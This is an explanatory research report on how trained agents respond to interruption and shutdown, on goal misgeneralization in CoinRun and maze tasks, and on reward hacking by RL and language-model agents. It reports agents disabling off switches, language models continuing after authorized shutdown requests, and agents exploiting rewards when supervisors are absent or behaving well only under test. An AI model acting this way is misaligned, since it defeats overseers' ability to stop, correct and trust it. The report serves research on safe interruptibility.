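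The values expressed in a model's answers can vary between seeds too. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained three models along five paths, with three seeds each, and measured their agreement with political-party positions. The typical standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and the path. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on fixed pairs of better and worse answers, generally reduced this variation. GRPO may increase it, because the model generates its own training answers.

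*Why2Speak* (2026) trained a language model with two rewards and measured, roughly, how much its actions depended on the reasoning it wrote. With a reward for accuracy, three seeds gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. With a reward for faithful reasoning, they gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. Each result was statistically significant within its run, yet the accuracy reward produced effects in opposite directions. A developer who trained only one model with each reward could have concluded that either reward was better, depending on the seeds.

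## How trained agents respond to interruption and overridden actions

An overseer sometimes has to replace an agent's action during training. A human driver may take the wheel, or a program may swap an unsafe motor command for a safe one before the robot executes it, which *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls action replacement. If such overrides reduce the agent's reward, it may learn to prevent them, depending largely on how its learning rule treats the replaced action.

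*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns 0. This lowers the average reward for fetching a box to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors. A robot that could reach its own off switch might learn to disable it instead.

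A developer could switch off learning during an interruption, but *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that the agent still collects less reward overall if the trial also ends at that point. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting interrupted episodes can bias the data. For example, if an operator steps in whenever a robot is about to drop a box, the remaining episodes contain no dropped boxes.

### Safe interruptibility

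Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, not as an event in the environment. The agent's actions then follow

θ · I(s) · π_INT(a | s) + [1 − θ · I(s)] · π(a | s)

Here π is the agent's own policy, and π_INT is the policy it must follow when interrupted, such as standing still. I(s) indicates whether the agent receives an interruption signal in state s, and θ is the probability that the signal takes effect.

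An agent is safely interruptible if, for any interruption rule I and any interruption policy π_INT, some schedule raises θ, the probability that an interruption takes effect, to 1 while the agent's own policy π still becomes optimal for the original task. However often the agent is interrupted, it must eventually act as well as if no more interruptions would happen. It should therefore neither avoid interruptions nor seek them.

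Suppose an operator in the two-step task forces the agent to go left on 70% of its visits to B, and the agent goes right on the rest. The estimates for B are already correct, at 3 for "right" and 0 for "left".

| Learning rule | Training target | Average target for "go" |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) | 2.7 |
| Sarsa | r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action executed next | 0.81 |
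| Safe Sarsa | r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is drawn from the agent's own policy | 2.7 |

If the operator intervenes on more than 63% of visits to B, the Sarsa agent learns to stop in A, where the operator never overrides it, because "stop" is worth 1. Q-learning's target does not depend on the forced action, and Orseau and Armstrong's Safe Sarsa modifies Sarsa so that its target doesn't either.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa isn't, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. If the operator forced "left" on every visit to B, the agent would never try "right" there, and its estimate of that action's value could stay at 0. Even a Q-learning agent would then stop in A.

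The interruption signal must sometimes fail so that the agent is guaranteed to explore enough. One schedule that satisfies the proof sets the exploration rate to c/log(t) and θ to 1 − c′/log(t) after t steps. With c′ = 1, the agent would ignore 7% of interruptions after a million steps. A smaller c′ makes the signal more reliable but slows exploration. This schedule covers the worst case, in which the operator tries to interrupt at every step, so the signal could be more reliable for an agent that is rarely interrupted.

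Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker version of the result for an idealized agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment but that no one could build. Greater learning ability therefore doesn't by itself make an agent resist interruption.

### An off switch and a bottle of whisky

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested deep reinforcement learning agents on grids of at most 10 by 10 cells. In most tasks, the agent loses 1 point per step and earns 50 for reaching a goal, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The researchers also scored each agent with a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measured what they wanted it to do.

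"AI Safety Gridworlds" compared Rainbow, an action-value method, with A2C, an on-policy actor-critic method. The researchers trained each agent for a million steps with 20 random seeds and dropped the worst quarter of the runs, partly because A2C sometimes suffered entropy collapse. The results therefore show how the agents behave when training goes reasonably well, not how often training fails.

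In the off-switch task, the agent has to pass through a cell where it has a 50% chance of being stopped until the episode ends. It can prevent this by detouring to a button that disables the interruption. Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and the detour takes 14. The direct route earns 40 points half the time and about −100 otherwise, an average of about −30, while the detour always earns 36.

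A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow didn't. A2C's critic learns from the rewards the agent actually collects, so interruptions lower its value estimates. In the two-step task under the 70% override, an accurate A2C critic would value "go" at 0.81, as Sarsa does.

Rainbow's indifference to interruption depended on a small code change that made it learn from the action executed rather than the action it chose. When the environment replaced "left" with "up", Rainbow recorded "up". Had it recorded "left", it would have learned that moving left often leaves the agent where it is, and would have treated the interruption as part of the task.

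The whisky task shows the drawback of this indifference. The agent earns 50 for reaching a gold coin and 5 more if it drinks whisky on the way, but the whisky raises its exploration rate to 0.9, so it then moves mostly at random. Rainbow drank the whisky and scored lower. Its Q-learning target values the state after drinking as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold. When Leike and colleagues gave Rainbow a Sarsa target instead, it learned to avoid the whisky.

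The researchers also had to turn off Rainbow's usual multi-step targets, because with three-step targets the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. Random and forced actions lower multi-step targets just as an older policy's mistakes do. Under the 70% override, the two-step target for "go" averages 0.81, the same as with Sarsa. Many recent action-value methods, including PQN, use multi-step targets, so a developer can't assume that interruptions won't affect what these methods learn.

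### Flawed rewards and changed conditions

Four other tasks had rewards that didn't match the hidden performance function. Rainbow and A2C exploited all four.

| Task | Flaw in the reward | What both agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| Absent supervisor | A shortcut costs 30 points, but only when a supervisor is present | Take the shortcut when the supervisor is absent |
| Boat race | Each clockwise move onto an arrow earns 3 points, even without finishing a lap | Move back and forth over an arrow |
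| Side effects | No penalty for pushing a box where it can't be moved back | Ignore whether the box can be moved back |
| Tomato watering | Points depend on how many tomatoes look watered | Stand in a bucket that makes every tomato look watered |

This is expected, because both methods maximize the reward they receive and have no information about the hidden function. Switching between them doesn't fix a flawed reward. Their off-switch behaviour differs because a forced action affects the two methods' targets differently.

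The agents also differed on the friend-or-foe task. In each of three rooms, the agent chooses between two boxes, one of which contains a reward. In the first room, a "friend" program puts the reward in the box it predicts the agent will choose. In the second, a "foe" puts it in the box the agent seems least likely to choose, and in the third the location is random. The agent does best by sticking to one box with the friend and choosing unpredictably with the foe.

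A2C learned a random policy where it needed one and performed almost optimally in all three rooms. Rainbow did well with the friend and, on most seeds, in the random room. With the foe, it learned to walk into a wall until ε-greedy exploration moved it left or right, which worked until the exploration rate fell close to 1%. A policy network can learn to give each box a probability of 50%, while an agent that takes the highest-valued action has to get its randomness from exploration.

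Rainbow and A2C both did badly when the environment changed after training. In the lava task, the bridge they had to cross was shifted by one cell in the test. Rainbow's average return was −72.5 and A2C's was −78.5, and some agents ran straight into the lava or bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. In a task on an island, both learned to reach the goal but stepped into the water more than 100 times during training, even though their observations included the distance to the water.

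### Why the on-policy label is not enough

Leike and colleagues explained the whisky and off-switch results by the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, argue that the objective behind the update is a better guide. They add one function to the usual Markov decision process:

P_A(a | π, s) = the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π

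Without overrides, the probability that the agent executes action a in state s is π(a | s). In general, this probability can depend on the whole policy, not only on the action chosen in the current state. It can therefore represent the effect of an overseer who tests the agent elsewhere before letting it act, as well as that of a broken motor or a limit on the agent's actions.

Langlois and Everitt compared four learners:

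- **Q-learning** has as its solution the best policy for the environment without overrides.
- **Virtual Sarsa** works like Safe Sarsa and has the same solution as Q-learning.
- **Empirical Sarsa** works like ordinary Sarsa. It takes account of overrides at later steps but not at the current one. In some tasks, no policy satisfies its equations.
- **An evolution strategy** tries variations of the policy and favours those with higher total reward. It makes no assumption about how actions lead to rewards, so it can learn to avoid overrides in any way that pays.

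To separate these objectives, the researchers built a task in which the agent chooses between a simulated job and a real one, and gets its choice 90% of the time. Completing the job properly earns 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. Before a real job starts, a supervisor tests the agent's policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real job and the agent loses 3 points.

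The table combines results from this task and from modified versions of the off-switch and whisky tasks. The average rewards follow from the rules of the simulation task, where an agent that always chose the real job and completed it properly would average 1.8.

| Learner | Chosen job | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
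| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Completes properly | Exploits | 2.7 | Yes | No |

All 100 runs of each learner ended with the same policy in the simulation task. Results on the other two tasks were also consistent at the end of training, although individual Virtual Sarsa runs sometimes switched strategies in the off-switch task, probably because the learning rate was fixed.

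The evolution strategy earned the most reward by behaving well in the test and exploiting the flaw in the real job. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are preferable despite their low rewards, because they exploit the flaw openly and the supervisor can see that the reward needs fixing. This advantage depends on the supervisor catching the attempts, because an agent that ignores oversight keeps trying to exploit the flaw and could succeed after a single missed check.

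Langlois and Everitt classify both Virtual and Empirical Sarsa as on-policy, yet the two respond differently to overrides. The disagreement with Leike's team is partly about terminology, because Virtual Sarsa learns the value of the agent's own policy from data that the overridden policy produced, which this report calls off-policy learning. But the on-policy label can't explain why Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy behave differently in the simulation task. Their objectives can explain the difference, since only the evolution strategy is rewarded for changing its behaviour in the test to avoid an override later.

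### Policy gradients and other actor-critic methods

The main experiments didn't include a policy-gradient learner. In an appendix, Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE on a single decision with three actions, worth 1, 0 and −1. The environment tended to execute actions to which the policy gave low probability. REINFORCE's final average reward was −0.54, slightly worse than the −0.46 of Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa, and far below the evolution strategy's 0.55.

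The policy-gradient formula assumes that the executed actions come from the agent's policy, and this result shows that REINFORCE can fail to maximize reward when they don't. It doesn't show whether REINFORCE would disable an off switch, because the task has no earlier decision that could prevent the override. If the override depends only on the state and the proposed action, a developer can make the formula valid again by recording the proposed action instead of the executed one, which makes the override part of the environment. REINFORCE would then have the same incentive to avoid interruptions as to avoid any other loss of reward.

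In the two-step task, REINFORCE has this incentive in A no matter how it records the actions in B, because the return after "go" includes the reward from the forced "left". Once the agent has learned to choose "right", the average return under the 70% override is 0.81 for "go", compared with 1 for "stop". Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a policy can easily be made safely interruptible.

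The actor-critic methods DDPG, TD3 and SAC probably respond to interruptions differently from A2C. Their critics compute targets with an action from the current actor rather than the next action in the data. With one-step targets and a replay buffer that records executed actions, they should ignore overrides much as Virtual Sarsa does. Langlois and Everitt didn't test these methods, but if this reasoning is right, two actor-critic agents could respond to an off switch in opposite ways.

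### Choosing what the agent should ignore

No learner in Langlois and Everitt's table handles both the off-switch task and the whisky task correctly. A learner that ignores overrides also ignores damage that makes its actions unreliable. *Discovering Agents* (2022) likewise notes that an agent generally gets less reward if it ignores what it knows about how its actions might be overridden.

A developer can get around this by choosing which action the agent records for each kind of override. When a human interrupts, a Q-learning agent should record the action it executed. When a worn gripper often fails to close, the agent should record the action it intended. "Close the gripper" then gets a lower value because it often fails, which gives the agent a reason to protect the gripper. In the whisky task, recording the intended action would similarly teach a Q-learning agent to avoid the bottle.

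This approach requires the developer to know in advance which overrides the agent should learn about. It also doesn't work for every override. In the simulation task, the supervisor's response depends on what the policy would do in another state, so the environment can't reproduce it from the current state and intended action alone.

An agent that ignores interruptions also doesn't prepare for them. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a related goal, "effective disbelief", in which the agent acts as if an event could never happen, and compares it to someone who would bet at any odds that a coin won't land heads. A robot that treats its nightly shutdown this way might be carrying a heavy load when the power goes off. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution, since the robot should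 accept the shutdown but finish or secure its work first.

Interruptions can affect agents that are never interrupted themselves. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. The passenger in the front car often brakes by hand, which slows both cars, but doesn't dare to when the rear car is too close, so the rear car learns to tailgate.

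Q-learning alone doesn't stop interruptions from changing what agents learn. Suppose two agents each earn 1 if both go right, while the first can earn 0.5 by going left. If an operator forces the second agent left 90% of the time, going right is worth only 0.1 to the first agent, so it learns to go left. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that their conditions for safe interruptibility hold if each agent observes everyone's actions and learns a value for each combination. Agents that learn values only for their own actions have to detect interruptions and discard the affected experience.

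### From proofs to deep networks

The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a table of values, learning rates that shrink in a particular way, and infinitely many visits to every state-action pair. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a network, and real training runs are finite. If an operator nearly always overrides one action, the network has very little data for estimating that action's value, as with untested actions in offline learning. The resulting estimation error could lead the agent to avoid or seek the interrupted state, even when trained with a Q-learning target.

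Rainbow's result on the off-switch task shows that a deep network can behave as the theory predicts, but it comes from one small grid after some tuning. Later work has also tried changing the reward. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained deep agents in gridworlds to have no preference between shorter and longer episodes. They measured this neutrality by the entropy of the episode lengths, in bits. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, and one that chooses the longer episode 90% of the time scores 0.47. The agents became almost perfectly neutral while remaining nearly as useful as possible. But a neutral agent isn't necessarily obedient, because if pressing a button were the only way to extend an episode, a perfectly neutral agent would still press it half the time.

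### Shutdown requests to language-model agents

Operators often interrupt a language-model agent by asking it to stop. The agent can interpret the request correctly and still continue, whereas an override takes effect regardless of the agent's policy.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven models responded to shutdown requests inserted into recordings of coding and terminal work. The models could check a signature to confirm that a request came from the authorized operator. Across 63,000 tests, they failed to comply with 0.8% of requests on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate of any model, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench.

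Some of these failures came from doubts about who had sent the request. Without the signature check, Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench rose to 47.5%, and the rate for another model, Fable 5, rose from 0% to 23%. But doubt can't explain all of the failures, because in the developer sessions 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Models often wrote that the task came first or that they were nearly finished, though such statements may not reveal the cause of the behaviour.

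A model that always stops isn't safe either, because it also obeys unauthorized shutdown requests. Biyani and colleagues hid such requests in files and query results. Without a signature check, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Qwen in none.

These tests measure finished models, so they can't show which part of training made a model continue. Clearer instructions may not solve the problem. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that in experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt instead of the user's message. The paper also notes that a model's output does nothing until another program executes it, so an operator can stop the agent through that program without the model's cooperation.

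If such forced stops happen during training, their effect again depends on the learning rule. Suppose an agent trained with GRPO makes eight attempts at a task, six succeed with a reward of 1, and an operator halts the other two, which earn 0. Every token in the halted attempts gets an advantage of −1.73, including those that had nothing to do with the halt. If hiding a risky step makes a halt less likely, this training rewards hiding it. Leaving halted attempts out of the batch removes the penalty, but it also removes any direct training signal against the behaviour that made the operator step in.

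## What trained agents pursue when conditions change

Two goals can earn an agent the same reward throughout training but different rewards once conditions change. If the reward is always at the right-hand end of a level, an agent may learn to go to the reward or simply to go right, and its training score is the same either way. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent stays capable in new conditions but pursues something other than the trained objective. The gridworld agents in the previous section scored well by exploiting flawed rewards, whereas an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores badly once conditions change, even though the reward may be exactly right.

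### The CoinRun experiments

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning agents. Its main example is CoinRun, a platform game from the Procgen set. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only for reaching a coin, which gives 10 points and ends the episode. The researchers trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, using a convolutional network shared by the actor and critic. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

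For the test, the researchers put the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They collected it somewhat more often than an agent that couldn't see it would have by accident, so the coin had some influence on their behavior.

The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of the training levels. A share of 2% greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. At a 2% share, an agent that ignored the coin would lose at most 2% of its training return. These few levels can still have a large effect because an agent that runs past the coin in one of them gets no reward, so the resulting updates can be large.

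Three maze tasks showed the same kind of failure with other cues.

| Task | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | The cheese is always in the upper right corner | The cheese can be anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Yellow line | A yellow line gives the reward | The maze has a yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Opening chests gives rewards, and there are twice as many chests as keys | There are twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

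The yellow-line result is an error only if the designer wanted lines, and nothing in training showed whether colour or shape mattered. The cheese result is more worrying because the agent kept using the corner as a guide even when the corner no longer predicted the reward perfectly. The researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, and the agent continued to rely on the corner until that region was quite large.

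Langosco and colleagues distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. The first is that the agent is pursuing a goal, and the second is that it is following a fixed rule that maps observations to actions. They calculate how likely the path is under each explanation, averaging over possible goals for the first and possible rules for the second. If the path is more likely under the first and the reward is low, the agent has misgeneralized its goal. In a small gridworld, this test gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directedness to paths that led to the goal's old location, and 7% to mostly random paths. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

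### Different proxies in the actor and the critic

Langosco and colleagues also measured the CoinRun critic's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The actor passed through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it reached it, even though the critic's value estimate was highest just to the left of the wall. An actor that followed the critic's estimates would have stayed there or come back. The reward was for the coin, but the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall and the actor had learned to move right.

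These three goals never conflicted in training. Reaching the coin ended the episode, so neither the actor nor the critic had any data on what lies beyond the wall. PPO doesn't force the actor's behavior to match the critic's values, since the critic only helps to scale the actor's updates. An action-value agent has no separate actor, so when it isn't exploring, its actions always match its own value estimates. It could still run to the wall if those estimates were wrong.

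The result is a warning for developers who want to monitor an actor with a critic. An alarm triggered by low estimated value would not have gone off as the agent ran past the coin. The critic's ranking would also have led a developer to expect the agent to stop at the wall. A critic is far from an independent check, because it learns from the same data as the actor and, here, shared most of a network with it.

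Changes in the critic's estimate may be more useful than its level. Suppose the estimate is 9.9 at the wall and 6 just beyond it, with no reward in between. With the γ of 0.999 used in these experiments, the TD error is 0.999 × 6 − 9.9 ≈ −3.9. In training, the agent reliably reached the coin after such high estimates, so a large negative error suggests that conditions have changed. This signal comes only after the agent has missed the coin, and it doesn't show what the agent is pursuing. A developer can learn more by testing the actor where the candidate goals conflict, as they did at the permeable wall.

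### Whether training produces agents that want reward

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reinforcement learning need not produce an agent that seeks reward. It calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if the agent reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

REINFORCE uses the reward only to scale updates to the policy network, which need not receive the reward as an input or represent it. Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The resulting updates strengthen whatever produced that behaviour, such as recognizing rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later learns that the button causes updates, its training has given it no reason to press the button.

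Training selects for high reward, but Turner argues that it selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in training, for example, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Proofs that an algorithm converges to the highest-reward policy don't settle whether trained agents pursue reward, because they assume that the agent tries everything, including seizing the button. A policy gradient can't directly reinforce behaviour that the agent never samples.

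In November 2022, Turner withdrew the essay's claim that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, because this isn't true in general. For example, when training uses a baseline, an action that earns less than the baseline becomes less likely. The revised essay describes training as using reward to make certain actions more likely in certain situations. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, including REINFORCE and PPO.

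CoinRun fits the argument. Training selected for getting reward, touching the coin, reaching the wall and moving right, and the actor learned to move right. But the experiment can't show what an agent would do if it had to choose between the reward and the task, because getting the coin was still both the task and the source of reward in the test, and the agent ignored it. The experiment also shows that an agent that doesn't seek reward isn't necessarily doing what the designer wanted, as Turner's robot does when it learns to tidy up.

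One reply is that a policy gradient can train a network that itself tracks reward. An online discussion, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, gives the example of a choice between two levers, only one of which gives reward. A network without memory learns to pull the rewarded lever and keeps pulling it after the rewards are swapped. A recurrent network that receives its past rewards as input and trains on many such swaps changes levers after perhaps five failures, even with its parameters frozen. The learning rule is still REINFORCE, but the trained policy adjusts its behaviour to the rewards it receives.

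CoinRun can't test this reply because the agents had no memory and saw one frame at a time. The lever example doesn't settle the dispute, because pulling the rewarded lever is the task, but it shows that the argument depends on what the network can observe and remember. Language models can keep a long record of earlier results in their context, and they are trained on text about rewards and grading before reinforcement learning begins. If a model sometimes reasons about how a grader will score its answer, and those answers score higher, a policy gradient will make that reasoning more common. Turner acknowledges that pretraining changes the starting point in ways the essay doesn't analyse.

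A second reply is that some agents compute predicted return explicitly. A Q-learning agent picks the action with the highest predicted return. AlphaGo's search favours moves with a high estimated chance of winning, based on both a value network and simulated games played to the end. A language-model system also selects for reward directly when it generates several answers and returns the one with the highest reward-model score. In a 2023 note, Turner excluded such methods from the essay's scope.

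The CoinRun critic shows the limits of this reply. It was trained to predict return, but predicted a high return at the wall whether or not there was a coin. A Q-network trained on the same levels could easily make the same mistake and send an agent to the wall. A planner with an exact simulator and the true reward function would do better, because its search would show that only the coin gives reward. A planner that had to learn the reward function from the same levels could also go wrong. Maximizing predicted return therefore leads an agent to the reward only where the predictions remain accurate in new conditions.

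### The influence of earlier training

An agent's goals can also depend on the order in which it learned its tasks. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 PPO agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. They trained 96 of these agents in a second stage, where the goal object was sometimes the same as in the first. They then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which one it reached first.

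The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although training had never asked them to choose. The researchers gave each object a score and modelled the choices as

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in the remaining quarter about 90% of the time.

After the second stage of training, agents often still favoured features of the first goal, even when the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, that feature became more influential and the second goal's new feature had less effect. Swapping the order of the two stages could therefore change what the agent pursued. All these agents used the same algorithm and were rewarded in the same way for reaching their goal, so a developer who knew only those facts couldn't have predicted the difference.

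Shape also usually attracted the agents more than colour did, and crosses attracted them most. Langosco and colleagues' yellow-line agent followed colour instead. The two teams used different objects and networks, so neither result supports a general rule about which feature an agent will follow. Brown and Young did, however, build a model that simulates how a few feature weights change during training. They report that it predicts agents' preferences accurately, even for types of training sequence it wasn't fitted to.

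### How value and policy networks generalize

A critic needs information that is irrelevant to the actor's choice of action. Suppose two mazes look nearly the same at the start and the correct first move in both is to go right, but the reward of 1 is 10 steps away in one and 50 in the other. With γ = 0.99, the starting states are worth 0.90 and 0.61. The critic has to distinguish the mazes to predict these values, perhaps by a detail in the background, while the actor can choose the correct move without distinguishing them.

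In 2021, Roberta Raileanu and Rob Fergus argued that sharing a network with a critic makes an actor overfit to its training levels. They gave the policy its own network, trained it to predict advantages instead of state values, and discouraged features that revealed which of two observations came first. Their agents generalized better to new Procgen levels. In 2025, Samuel Garcin and colleagues found that when the actor and critic have separate networks, the actor's mainly represents information that matters for choosing actions, while the critic's mainly represents values and dynamics.

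This difference may explain the CoinRun result. The critic had to predict how soon the reward would come, and the end wall was a good cue, while the actor only needed to keep moving right. But the actor wouldn't have learned to seek the coin even with separate networks, because the coin was at the end of every level in its data too.

Researchers have also compared the families on adversarial inputs, which are images with tiny changes chosen to cause errors. In 2017, Sandy Huang and colleagues attacked agents trained with DQN, TRPO and A3C on four Atari games. Changes too small for a person to notice greatly reduced the scores of all three. DQN was the most vulnerable in several games, but four games are too few to rank the families. An attack designed for one agent often worked on another, even one trained with a different algorithm. Explicit planning isn't a reliable defence either. In 2023,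 Tony Wang and colleagues trained adversaries that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, a superhuman Go program that uses tree search.

Agents can fail even when a change makes the game easier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents on about 30 variations of 17 Atari games, most of them simplifications that people handle without trouble. In one variation of Pong, the opponent's paddle stands still while the ball moves towards the agent. Agents often infer the ball's position from the opponent's paddle, which normally follows the ball, so they play worse in this variation.

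The comparison covered three action-value methods (DQN and two methods derived from it) and two actor-critic methods (PPO and IMPALA). All five scored significantly lower on the variations, though IMPALA stayed above human level on average. Blüml and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than the algorithm. PPO and the three action-value agents all used the same type of network and failed in similar ways, which supports the claim that the choice of algorithm matters less. But IMPALA used a more complex network as well as a different algorithm, so its better result can't be credited to the architecture alone. Lower scores also don't show that an agent has the wrong goal, because a Pong agent that loses track of the ball may only have become less capable.

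### Reward exploitation by language-model agents

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the gridworlds from the previous section into text. As in the original tasks, the observed reward can differ from a hidden one. The absent-supervisor task penalizes a shortcut only if a supervisor is present. Before any training on these tasks, GPT-5-mini averaged 28 points of observed reward there but only 13 of hidden reward. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini moved back and forth over one arrow, while the reasoning model Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps.

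The prompts didn't state the goal, so these scores partly measure how well a model guesses it. When the researchers told another Qwen model to complete laps, its hidden reward in the boat race rose from −9 to 22. The reasoning model scored 48 without that instruction. High hidden rewards could also be misleading. In the off-switch task, the reasoning model scored well because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect and walked into it.

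To see what reinforcement learning adds, Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before training, the models scored near the minimum on both observed and hidden reward. In the absent-supervisor task, training raised the 14-billion-parameter model to about 40 points of observed reward and 25 of hidden reward, improving both but opening a gap between them. In the boat race, the trained 7- and 14-billion-parameter models reached about 22 points of observed reward but almost no hidden reward.

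The researchers tried giving credit to individual steps, prompting the models to explore, and showing them 10 earlier steps instead of two, but none of these changes fixed this. An entropy bonus of 0.01 made no difference, and one of 0.1 made the outputs incoherent. The researchers attribute the failures to poor exploration, since the models settle on a rewarding strategy before they discover the intended one.

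This explanation seems incomplete, because exploration can show an agent the intended behaviour but gives it no reason to prefer it, and in these tasks that behaviour hardly earns more reward. At 3 points per arrow and −1 per step, a boat-race lap of eight steps and four arrows earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points, and moving back and forth over one arrow for eight steps earns the same. The reasoning model that completed laps got an observed reward of 24, close to the trained models' 22. In the absent-supervisor task, the shortcut earns more than the detour when the supervisor is absent.

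An additional safety signal can supply that reason. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) tested language models with fixed parameters. After every few episodes, the model reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. In one version it received only the reward, while in another it also received a warning after each dangerous step, without an explanation. In a box-pushing task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reward alone earned a reward of 45 but scored only 35 on the hidden measure. With warnings it scored 43 on both, because it had learned to push the box where it could be moved back.

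Gallego also reports that reviewing only rewards makes models exploit them more, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the box-pushing task, fixed prompts without review gave almost the same results as reviewing only rewards. In the boat race, Claude's hidden score fell from 20 to −10 when it reviewed only rewards, but its visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5, which looks more like a bad strategy than successful exploitation. Each result comes from only three seeds. The warnings are also hard to provide because someone has to recognize dangerous steps reliably, although false alarms on half of the safe steps reduced average hidden performance by only 15%.

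### Searching for the situations that reveal a wrong goal

Adding random coins to CoinRun was easy because the researchers knew which feature had misled the agent. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a method that searches for such situations automatically. It uses the policy's regret in each level:

regret = highest achievable return − the policy's return

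Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels. In minimax-regret training, an adversary chooses the levels where the policy's regret is highest, and the policy learns to reduce that regret.

Suppose a mouse earns 1 for finding cheese, which lies in the corner in 99% of training levels. Ignoring discounting, a policy that always goes to the corner earns 0.99 on average. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible return may well stop with this policy, which would earn nothing if the cheese were always elsewhere. The adversary would instead choose only levels with the cheese elsewhere, where the policy's regret is 1. The researchers prove that if the agent can observe the whole level, a policy within ε of the best minimax regret is also within ε of the best return on any mix of the available levels.

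In tests on three maze tasks with PPO, agents given ordinary training needed the informative levels to make up about 10% of the mix in two tasks and 1% in the third, so CoinRun's 2% isn't a general threshold. The strongest version of regret-based training worked in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%. However, it calculated the highest achievable return exactly, which is rarely possible outside such small mazes.

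Practical versions have to estimate that return, for example from the agent's best result so far in the level. If an agent has never opened more than one of three chests and still opens one, its estimated regret is 0, although the true regret is 2. In the keys-and-chests task, one regret-based method with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. The method also needs a way to generate informative levels and a reward that is correct in them, because it can't detect when the reward differs from what the designer wanted.

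### Which levers depend on the family

The boat race is a rare case where researchers have tested all three families on the same flawed reward. Rainbow, A2C and language models trained with GRPO all learned to move back and forth. A developer could discourage this by deducting 3 points for each move back off an arrow. A lap would still earn 4 points, but each back-and-forth pair of moves would lose 2. Laps would then earn more, so any learner that improves its return would have an incentive to stop moving back and forth.

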